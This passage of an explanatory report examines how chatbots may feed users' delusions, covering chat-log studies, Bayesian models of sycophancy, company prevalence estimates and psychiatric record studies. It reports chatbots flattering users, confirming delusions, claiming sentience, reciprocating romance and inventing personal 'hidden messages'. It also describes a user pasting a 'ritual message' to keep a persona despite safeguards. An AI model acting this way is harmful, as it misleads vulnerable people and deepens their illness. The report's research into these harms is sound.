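But the length of a single conversation cannot be the whole explanation. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, the median conversation had only 14 messages, although the longest had 5,067. Conversations also did not simply grow longer as people became more involved. Of the 14 participants who shared more than one, only two had their longest conversation in the second half of their history. A belief must therefore persist between conversations, and the obvious reason is that the user still holds it the next day.

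Chatbots can also carry a delusion from one conversation to the next, because many now store facts about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. Some participants created their own form of memory. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another, refining it along the way. Another invented a greeting to check that the chatbot was still the same one. Mehta and colleagues' model resets its totals to zero with every new conversation, so their figures leave out anything carried over in these ways.

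### Sentience, romance and mystical language

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and in nearly all the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or be conscious. Moore and colleagues noticed that some users formed a friendship with the chatbot and believed they were making fantastical scientific discoveries with it, while others fell in love with it. The chatbots went along with both. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

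Several of these relationships began as fiction. One user was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love after it wrote love letters. Another wrote stories about the cosmos, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually came to believe it was one of the mystical beings in the stories. A chatbot that stays in character is doing what the user asked, but the conversation may look much the same after the user stops pretending.

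A belief that the chatbot is conscious can support other beliefs, because agreement from another mind seems like independent confirmation in a way that agreement from a tool does not. The belief also makes the conversation harder to leave. Participants worried that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and Moore and colleagues think, from reading the logs, that this fear fed delusions about AI developers. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious machines.

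Mystical language is also hard for the user to check. A user can test whether a formula breaks encryption, but when a chatbot tells a man who believes he has supernatural powers that he is "learning to walk with infinity inside him", no test could show that this is wrong.

There is little evidence, however, that people are more easily persuaded by a chatbot that seems sentient. Dohnány and colleagues cite one experiment on general knowledge in which people's belief shifts depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was. A general-knowledge quiz is very different from a month of intimate conversation, but the result suggests that a chatbot may be able to mislead someone just by seeming knowledgeable, even if it doesn't seem alive. That would fit the published accounts of Brooks's case, which centre on mathematics.

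### The amplification spiral

In *Characterizing the spiral* (June 2026), Augustin, Pollak and Morrin hypothesise that three features of chatbots matter most and that they combine in an "amplification spiral", a term borrowed from people who have been through one.

They call the first one "linguistic alignment", the tendency of a chatbot to copy the user's wording and sentence structure. Earlier research found it in 16 language models, which matched their partners in features such as message length and the use of small function words. In 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the chatbot adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users drifted towards the chatbot's language more gradually. A chatbot can mirror a user's language without agreeing with what they say, but the mirroring probably makes it easier to trust.

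Hyperpersonalised generation is their name for new content that a chatbot builds out of the user's own history and beliefs. In an example they take from press reports, a user asked ChatGPT to examine the receipt from a Chinese meal for hidden messages. The chatbot showed sycophancy, the remaining feature, by praising his eye and agreeing that the receipt needed a full analysis. It then claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. These details went beyond agreement and gave him new material for his suspicions, all of it about his own life.

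A chatbot will go on producing material for as long as the user keeps writing, whereas friends who listen to a strange theory eventually get tired or irritated, or go home. Augustin and colleagues see this lack of a natural end as one of the conditions that let personalised content pile up.

They are wary of the comparison with *folie à deux*. In the classical condition, as they describe it, a dominant partner passes an existing delusion to someone else, but a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. They prefer to say that the user and chatbot construct the delusion together, through a gradual drift in meaning that nobody interrupts. The two accounts are otherwise compatible, and Dohnány and colleagues also use "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand.

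Each of the three features has some evidence behind it, but nobody has shown that they combine in the way the hypothesis requires. Augustin and colleagues say so, and add that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They suspect that sycophancy matters most of the three. Simulations give this some support, and one mathematical model suggests that sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational user. A controlled study of people with harmless false beliefs could begin to separate the features' effects, for example by using a chatbot that remembers everything about its users but contradicts them when they are wrong. The study would also have to vary how firmly the chatbot keeps to its earlier answers, which is not one of the three features but was the strongest influence in Mehta and colleagues' analysis.

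The hypothesis does not explain why the process it describes takes hold of only a minority of users. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes a similar cycle, in which everyday use leads to trust and then to personal disclosure, but warns that the user's vulnerability may come first. That vulnerability may lead them to spend hours a day with a chatbot, which may then make their condition worse. A chat log cannot show which came first, because it does not record how the user was before the first message.

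## Could a perfectly rational user be misled too?

A delusional spiral may not require any weakness in the user, such as loneliness, careless thinking or an unnoticed illness. In 2026, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead a user who weighs every piece of evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Some of their simulated users still became almost certain of something false.

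### The model

The conversation concerns a single true-or-false question. Suppose it is whether a vaccine is safe, and that the vaccine is in fact safe. The user starts undecided, at 50%, and talks to the bot for 100 rounds. Each round has four steps, which Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, restates:

1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is safe, she says so 70% of the time.
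2. The bot privately draws two data points, such as the results of two small studies. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth (safety) and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood (danger).
3. The bot reports one result. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and in the basic version it may make the result up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
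4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies her odds on each answer by how well that answer predicted the report.

A catastrophic spiral is a conversation in which the user at some point becomes more than 99% sure of the falsehood.

The basic user is naive, meaning she assumes the bot is impartial. A report of danger has a 3/5 chance if the vaccine is dangerous and a 2/5 chance if it is safe, so each one multiplies her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, her odds are 1.5^12, or about 130 to one, which is 99.2% confidence. With a difference of 11, her confidence would be 98.9%, just below the threshold for a catastrophic spiral.

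An impartial bot can also bring her to this point by bad luck, but the chance that misleading reports ever outnumber accurate ones by 12 is only (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. A sycophantic bot compounds bad luck, because a few early reports of danger make her more likely to say that the vaccine is dangerous, which gives the bot more opportunities to confirm it.

### A bot that never lies

Making the bot truthful would not fully solve this, because it could still choose which of its two results to mention. When the user says the vaccine is dangerous, a fully sycophantic truthful bot needs only one result that points that way. The chance that both results point to safety is 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%, so the bot can support her false view in the other 64% of rounds. An impartial bot would do so in 40%. When she says the vaccine is safe, the sycophantic bot can support her in 84% of rounds.

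These numbers imply a tipping point. The derivation that follows does not come from the paper. If p is the user's belief in the truth, she voices the truth with probability p, and the chance that the next report points to the truth is

0.84p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.48p

If p, her belief in the truth, falls below about 29%, the next report is more likely than not to mislead her, so she tends to drift towards the falsehood. If she starts at 50%, she passes this point once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by three, which lowers her belief to 23%. She can still recover, but she would need a lucky run of accurate reports.

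By the same reasoning, the tipping point for a truthful bot that is sycophantic only some of the time is 0.5 − 0.208/π, or about 8% at π = 0.5. Below π = 0.42 there is no tipping point, and the reports favour the truth whatever she believes. She may still spiral, but only through a run of bad luck, which sycophancy makes more likely.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each setting. With naive users and a bot that could make things up, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%. At 100%, half the users became more than 99% sure of the falsehood, according to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. At that setting, the bot only repeats what the user has said, so its replies contain no information about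 the vaccine. The user is therefore as likely to end up believing the falsehood as the truth, depending on chance early in the conversation.

Truthful bots caused fewer spirals, but the rate still rose with sycophancy and was again significantly above the baseline at 10% sycophancy. If conversations with a fully sycophantic truthful bot could go on for ever, about 15% of naive users would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood (a rough worst-case estimate from the model's numbers, again calculated outside the paper). Truthfulness therefore greatly reduces the risk but leaves it far above the 0.8% from an impartial bot.

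Chandra and colleagues also tried warning the user. Their informed user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports but not how often it does so (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises her estimate of π along with her view of the vaccine. If the bot keeps agreeing with her, she grows suspicious and gives its reports less weight.

When Konigsberg ran the model again with a high sycophancy rate, about 45% of naive users became deluded, compared with close to zero informed users. In the original simulations, informed users facing a bot that could lie still spiralled more often than the baseline when the sycophancy rate π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards, they spiralled less often because the flattery became obvious. These users' confidence mostly stayed near 50%, so they avoided the falsehood without learning the truth.

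Ville's inequality, a general property of Bayes' rule, implies that the remaining danger is small. If the bots that informed users meet vary in sycophancy as those users expect, then, averaged over all those bots, at most one conversation in 99 can ever bring a user to 99% confidence in a falsehood. That is about 1%, barely more than the 0.8% from an impartial bot. Even an informed, rational user can therefore be misled, but nearly all the large effects in the model come from users who wrongly trust the bot. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very slight increase can be dangerous at scale.

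### Why truthful flattery is harder to notice

When both protections were combined, so that an informed user talked to a truthful bot, spirals were still rarer than among naive users. But they rose with sycophancy and were significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. For informed users, the truthful sycophantic bot was more dangerous than the one that could lie.

Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones, and the model's results support this. While a user is undecided, an impartial bot agrees with her in half of all rounds. A fully sycophantic bot that lies agrees every time. An impartial bot would agree ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so she soon notices the difference. A fully sycophantic but truthful bot agrees in about 74% of rounds. An impartial bot would agree at least seven times in ten about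 17% of the time, so she would need a much longer conversation to tell the two apart.

Detection matters because a user who knew what the bot was doing could correct for it. Suppose she says the vaccine is dangerous and knows the bot is truthful but fully sycophantic. A supporting report should multiply her odds on danger by only 1.31, since the bot would probably have found a supporting result even if the vaccine were safe. A contradicting report should divide them by 2.25, because it means both results went against her. The naive user multiplies or divides by 1.5, so she gives too much weight to agreement and too little to disagreement.

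### Where the assumptions matter

Real people are not necessarily easier to mislead than the ideal user, although Chandra and colleagues present her as an upper limit on human robustness. The naive user calculates perfectly, but she trusts the bot completely and never reconsiders, however often it agrees with her. Real people reason less well, but they also forget, get bored, distrust flatterers and hold on to what they already think, and some of these habits would protect them. As The Decoder points out, real users are likely to behave very differently from the model's, and how often real conversations spiral remains an open question.

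The user in the model also has no other source of information. Suppose that after each reply from a fully sycophantic truthful bot, she reads one equally informative fact from an impartial source. By the same reasoning as before, the tipping point falls from 29% to about 8%. With two such facts per reply, it disappears. The model therefore fits someone who rarely consults anyone or anything else, like Allan Brooks before he asked a second chatbot.

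A true-or-false question with a 50:50 start leaves out much of what makes a delusion strange, because most people who come to believe that they live in a simulation did not begin undecided. If the model's user starts out 99% sure of the truth, she voices the falsehood in only one round in a hundred, and a sycophantic bot confirms her true belief in the other 99. Sycophancy in this model therefore reinforces true beliefs as readily as false ones. To explain how an outlandish idea gets started, the model would need an addition, such as a user who floats ideas she does not yet believe or a bot that suggests new ones.

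The user in the model also cannot end the conversation. A catastrophic spiral takes at least 12 replies, and many real conversations are shorter, although a belief can carry over from one to the next. Letting users leave would prevent some spirals, but it could also make the remaining conversations worse on average if people who feel admired stay and those who hear something unwelcome leave.

### Feedback and other people

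Later models relax some of these assumptions. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), Gallacher's model lets the bot's sycophancy change with the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral and can produce sycophancy that nobody built in. This finding depends on flattery making users more satisfied, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether it does.

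The same three researchers had already replaced the separate rounds with continuous change. In Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, H is the log-odds that the user gives to the delusion, so zero means undecided. In the simplest case, it changes at the rate

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

Here a is the strength of the bot's echoing multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery, and r is how strongly she tends to return to doubt. The function sinh H is close to H when H is small and much larger when H is large. Any leaning fades if a is less than 2r, but if a is greater, even a tiny leaning grows until she settles on one side. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, for example, she ends up about 90% sure of one answer or the other. Good outside evidence can push her back if it is strong enough. As in the earlier model, a bot that picks out convenient truths is harder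 to counter than one that makes things up. The equation shows that a sudden tipping point is possible, but nobody has measured a or r in real people, so its location is unknown.

Konigsberg adds a friend to the simulation, who talks to the user after the user has talked to the bot. In about 120,000 simulated trials, a naive user of a fully sycophantic bot shifted her friend's belief by about 10% over ten rounds. Restricting the bot to facts cut this shift by about 85%. An informed user was rarely deluded herself, but she passed on 85 to 95% as much distortion as a naive one. Konigsberg concludes that teaching individuals to be careful does little for the people around them, and suggests that moderate-sounding errors spread because they arouse no suspicion.

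That explanation cannot account for the simulated result, because the friend in the model trusts every speaker equally. A better explanation is that Konigsberg measures contagion by comparing the friend's belief with what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial bot. An informed user who has learned nothing from a sycophantic bot has nothing useful to pass on, so her friend ends up less sure of the truth than in the impartial case, which counts as contagion. This loss is real but much milder than spreading a delusion.

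Konigsberg's friend only listens, but in *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh and colleagues simulate a network of people who influence one another and each have a sycophantic bot. Ordinary friends did not correct one another because they were being misled too, and the whole network stayed stuck in the false belief. The network abandoned that belief when a few well-connected members, the "teachers", moved towards the truth. If the teachers began with the same false belief, a few fast learners did better than many slow ones. But the researchers assume that teachers find the truth and ignore social pressure, which is the hardest part in practice.

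### Tests with real people

Two experiments offer some evidence on whether people behave like the model's users, but their results differ. Batista and Griffiths (2026) began with similar mathematics in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They showed that if a chatbot picks its examples to fit whatever hypothesis a rational user states, each user grows more confident in her own belief, but the average belief across many users does not change. A survey of average opinion would therefore miss the effect.

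They then asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but the example suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and saw another set from a GPT-5.1 chatbot. When the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. When it chose sets without special instructions, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. With random sets, confidence fell by 56.8 points, as expected when new examples keep ruling out people's guesses.

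The chatbot's examples obeyed the true rule, so this was close to a real version of the truthful sycophantic bot. Its choice of examples seems to have mattered more than its tone, because 11.8% of people found the rule with a chatbot told to praise them enthusiastically. The task was brief, though, and participants had no stake in the answer. More people also dropped out before the final rating when they saw random sets (16.1%) than when a chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses (1.8%), which may have distorted the comparison of confidence.

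Over a wider range of decisions, chatbots had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing those who leaned opposite ways closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82.3% expected the two groups to move further apart.

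A version of the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic reduced this moderating effect, but its users still ended up no further apart than people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias, and it did make people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which counts against the assumption behind Gallacher's feedback loop.

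The result is compatible with the model of Chandra and colleagues, in which a truthful bot with a low sycophancy rate leads most users to the truth. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that real people must do worse than the ideal user. But each conversation dealt with a single new task, so the chatbot could not build on weeks of earlier agreement.

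## How many chatbot users show signs of losing touch with reality?

Transcripts, simulations and short experiments can show how a chatbot might mislead someone, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Measuring that requires searching ordinary users' conversations, and the companies that run the chatbots hold nearly all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published results from such a search. OpenAI counted users who seemed to be unwell, while Anthropic counted conversations in which its chatbot might have distorted the user's view of reality.

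### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the three figures would count them more than once.

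ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. From that figure, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that each of the other groups had 1.2 million. The 560,000 could be off by 40,000 either way from rounding alone, because any share between 0.065% and 0.075% would appear as 0.07%.

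OpenAI has disclosed little about its method. Its staff wrote guides to what worrying conversations look like, and outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. The estimate came from a statistical sample of conversations in one recent month, according to Antena 3's *Compania OpenAI a fost dată în judecată pentru omor din culpă*, a Romanian report based on the New York Times. OpenAI's post does not give the sample size or the error rates of the software that searched it. The company's guide to mental health covers both isolated delusions and full psychosis, but the post does not make clear whether an isolated delusion counts towards the 0.07%. OpenAI warns that the figures are an initial analysis and may change materially.

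The same post estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo calculated that this is 1.8 million of about 18 billion messages a week. That is roughly three for each of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's count, although rounding means the figure could be anywhere from under two to nearly five. Allan Brooks's conversation ran to over a million words in three weeks, so the typical person in the count was probably not in a spiral like his. But a few thousand people in deep trouble and a great many who each made one odd remark could also produce an average of three.

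A weekly rate also doesn't determine how many different people show signs over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At the earlier rate of 0.07%, that would be about 630,000 people. Platformer had hoped for new prevalence figures within six months or a year. A year later, the OpenAI figures in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* were mostly test scores, which don't measure how many users are in crisis. One example was how often newer models followed safety policies in simulated conversations about self-harm.

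### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to study what they call disempowerment. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs about reality less accurate, or leads to value judgements or actions that do not fit the user's own values.

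To protect privacy, the team studied patterns in people's chats using Clio, a tool in which language models read the chats instead of researchers. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales and wrote short descriptions of what happened in them. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

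One scale measured reality distortion potential, or how much a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality. A conversation counted as mild if Claude let a minor factual error pass, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

Many of the conversations rated on this scale had little to do with psychosis. Among some 7,200 that Opus rated moderate or severe, the most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling, and Claude's most common fault was sycophantic agreement. It rarely invented facts outright. But some severe cases closely resemble the spirals in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected. In one group, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence services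 were persecuting the user. In another, it agreed with users that they were prophets or divine beings.

Sharma and colleagues found that 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, could lead to reality distortion. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* misreported this as the share that "led to" it. The researchers looked separately for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user who said that Claude had opened their eyes and then ended a relationship or confronted a supposed conspirator, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think the true rate is probably higher, because people can act on a false belief without returning to tell Claude about it.

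Errors by the rating model could make the figures too high or too low. In more than 95% of test cases, its rating was within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated as severe would still meet it, and the severe rate depends on telling those two levels apart.

### Did the problem grow, and did users mind?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers instead looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain the whole increase.

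Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time the rise began, but it continued gradually over several months, which a new model alone would not explain. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models could also raise the rate without any new harm, by reducing other complaints. Suppose that 100 ratings include 50 complaints about broken code and two disempowering conversations, a rate of 2%. If a better model halves the complaints about code, the same two conversations make up 2.7% of the remaining 75 ratings.

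Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief also scored above average. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often because they already regretted it. Users who have come to believe in a conspiracy usually don't know that something went wrong, unlike those who regret sending a message. A thumbs-up signal like the one OpenAI used in April 2025 could therefore reward replies that misled people. The evidence is indirect, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated franker replies.

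### Why the rates do not compare

OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users and Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, so their similarity is a coincidence. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations a week, with ten messages in each. One person spends a single conversation on a delusion, which shows in five of the messages. That is 0.1% of users, 0.01% of conversations and 0.005% of messages. If that person spent all ten conversations on the delusion, the share of conversations would rise tenfold, but the share of users would not change.

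The companies also looked for different things. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user, and Anthropic rated what the chatbot's replies might do, so neither count establishes that a chatbot made anyone ill. OpenAI's count would include a man in a psychotic episode even if the chatbot gave him a careful, sensible answer, but Anthropic's would not. Anthropic's could include a healthy woman if the chatbot assured her that her former boyfriend secretly loves her.

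The rate also depends on what people use a chatbot for. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot with the same faults but fewer programmers among its users would have a higher overall rate. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and Claude's mix of subjects would have 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

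The definition a study uses can change the rate it finds many times over. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to search 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that real people explicitly sought help for a psychological problem in 0.21% of conversations, while 4.90%, about 23 times as many, touched on mental health in any way. They recommend that companies and researchers report crises, clinical questions and general emotional talk separately.

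Other published figures count psychologists or individual accounts. In an American Psychological Association survey in April 2026, 15% of more than 1,200 psychologists reported that patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. Each psychologist sees many patients, so the share of patients affected could be much smaller. For example, if each had 50 patients and one patient in 300 were affected, about 15% of psychologists would have at least one such patient. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who answered a survey about harm to themselves or someone they knew. These cases are useful, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many people could have responded.

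### How an accurate detector can mislead

Even with one definition and one unit, rare conditions are hard to count. If 200 of a million users (0.02%) were losing touch with reality, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.05% of everyone else would find 180 real cases and flag about 500 unaffected people. The company would report 680 people, or about 0.07% of users, and only 26% of them would be real cases.

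These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its detector's error rates. In general, if p is the true rate, s the share of real cases that the detector catches and f the share of unaffected people it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When a condition is rare, a small change in f greatly changes the estimate of p. If f were 0.06% instead of 0.05%, the same report of 680 people would imply a true rate of about 0.009%, less than half as high.

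A detector can also miss so many people that the reported rate is too low. If 0.12% of users were affected, and the detector caught half of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the rest, the reported rate would again be 0.07%. True rates at least six times apart can therefore produce the same published figure. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, explaining that a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company adds that it must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

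Testing a detector on conversations where delusions are common does not show how well it would work on general chatbot traffic. Mehta and colleagues tested their AI labeller on chat logs from people whom chatbots had harmed. They counted a user message as delusional if at least two of three human raters judged it so. By that standard, 67% of the messages the labeller flagged were delusional, and it caught 80% of the delusional messages. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that it also flagged about 6% of the messages that were not delusional. If only one message in 5,000 were delusional, about three in every 1,000 flags from a detector with those error rates would be correct. The human raters also agreed with one another only moderately, so part of the measured error comes from their judgments.

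The count by McBain and colleagues may have a similar weakness. In a test on 370 conversations, their classifier wrongly flagged 5% of those that were not about mental health. If it did the same across the whole collection, false alarms alone could account for nearly all of the 4.90%. However, that error rate may not apply to the whole collection. The test results imply that the classifier flagged about 14% of the test conversations, well above 4.90%, so the test and the final count probably used different cut-offs. The paper's narrow margin of error, from 4.84% to 4.95%, covers only chance variation in the sample, not mistakes by the classifier. The same is true of the margins Sharma and colleagues give.

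### The base rate of psychosis

Even if all 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate are unwell, that would not show that ChatGPT made them so, because any group of 800 million people includes many with a psychotic illness. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300 worldwide. At that rate, a random 800 million people would include about 2.7 million with schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's figure.

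These figures also don't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy. Many people with schizophrenia have few symptoms in a given week, especially if they are receiving treatment. Others may not use a chatbot, or may never mention their symptoms to it. OpenAI's count also includes signs of mania, which the schizophrenia figure does not. An illness that someone has had for years is also different from a new one. Psychotic disorders begin in roughly 25 people per 100,000 each year, which would be about 200,000 new cases among 800 million people.

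The available comparison for suicide is even less exact. In the United States, 12.6% of people aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, according to figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness that Platformer quotes. OpenAI's 0.15% covers users of all ages over one week, and includes only those who expressed possible suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT.

Suppose that ChatGPT set off psychosis in one user in 100,000 over a year, and that each person stayed ill for three months. That would be 8,000 people a year and about 2,000 in any given week. They would make up less than half a percent of the 560,000, and rounding to 0.07% hides differences of tens of thousands. The total therefore cannot confirm or rule out an effect of that size. Hospital records can at least confirm a diagnosis. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes research at one large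 medical centre which suggests that AI-associated cases do occur but are rare.

### What outsiders would need

Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the gap in knowledge largely on companies deliberately withholding information. Anthropic has published the instructions and rating scales from its study, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis of Claude without access to the conversations.

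Users can sometimes provide transcripts of their conversations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, studied Brooks's transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. One donated transcript can show whether a tool recognises a known case, but not how often the tool raises false alarms among millions of other users.

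To estimate what share of flagged accounts are real cases, independent clinicians would need to read a random sample of them in a secure setting that protected users' privacy. In the example with a million users, the detector flags only 680 accounts, so clinicians could read them all. On a much larger service, a random sample of 1,000 flagged accounts would give the share to within about three percentage points. Missed cases would be much harder to find. The detector in the example misses 20 people in a million, so clinicians would have to read about 50,000 unflagged accounts to expect to find one. They could read fewer by concentrating on accounts that the detector had nearly flagged, if the company shared the detector's scores.

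Researchers would also need the exact definitions, and separate rates for users, conversations and messages. They could follow a trend only if the detector stayed the same, or if the company ran each new version on a stored sample of old conversations. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its tools keep changing. It would have to count distinct users over months to learn whether the 560,000 are mostly the same people each week. Because a transcript cannot confirm a diagnosis, some users would have to agree to a clinical interview or let researchers link their chats to their medical records.

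## Do chatbots cause psychosis or worsen it in people already at risk?

Researchers in Tennessee and Denmark have searched psychiatric records for patients whose notes mention chatbots. Unlike chat logs, these records contain a diagnosis. The findings fit better with chatbots worsening a psychosis that has already begun than with chatbots starting one in a healthy person, but neither study could establish cause.

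Chatbot use and psychosis could occur together for at least four reasons. A chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who had no symptoms, or worsen an illness that had already begun. It might only supply the subject of a delusion, so that a man who would once have believed that his neighbours were watching him now believes that ChatGPT is. Or the illness might come first and lead the person to use a chatbot. Someone who has started to sense hidden meanings in ordinary events, and whose friends are tired of hearing about them, may well turn to a chatbot because it answers at any hour.

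Several of these explanations can be true of the same patient. In the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*, the university's head of psychiatry explains that psychosis often starts after a trigger, such as a strong drug or a breakup, in someone with an underlying vulnerability. Many people with early signs never develop the illness, according to Kwame McKenzie of the Center for Addiction and Mental Health, quoted in Știrile ProTV's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*. If a chatbot triggers psychosis in such a person, it has caused an illness that might never have occurred. Evidence that most patients were already vulnerable therefore doesn't settle whether the chatbot caused their illness, which depends on how they would have fared without it.

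### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions that involved AI, so they decided to count them. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They looked for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept only patients with a psychotic diagnosis, which left 73. According to the study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes and judged that 28 of these patients had what the study calls AI psychosis.

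Those 28 people are about one in 7,700 of the patients. Many of the others had presumably sought help for depression, anxiety or something else unrelated to psychosis, so the share among psychotic patients must be higher.

The raters also assigned the chatbot one of four roles in each case. An amplifier worsens existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas. A catalyst sets off new symptoms in someone who was well. A co-author develops a harmful story with the patient over many exchanges, and an object is what the delusion is about. The raters judged the chatbot an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one.

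This is compatible with the study's other main result, that 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, because psychosis usually develops gradually. A patient may have spent months growing more suspicious before anyone made a diagnosis. A chatbot that reinforces the suspicion during those months is an amplifier, even though the patient has never been psychotic before. Even if all three catalyst cases were first episodes, the raters saw some other role for the chatbot in the other 14 first-episode patients.

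Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in this early phase find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers". Her account combines two of the four explanations, that the illness draws people to the chatbot and that the chatbot then makes the illness worse.

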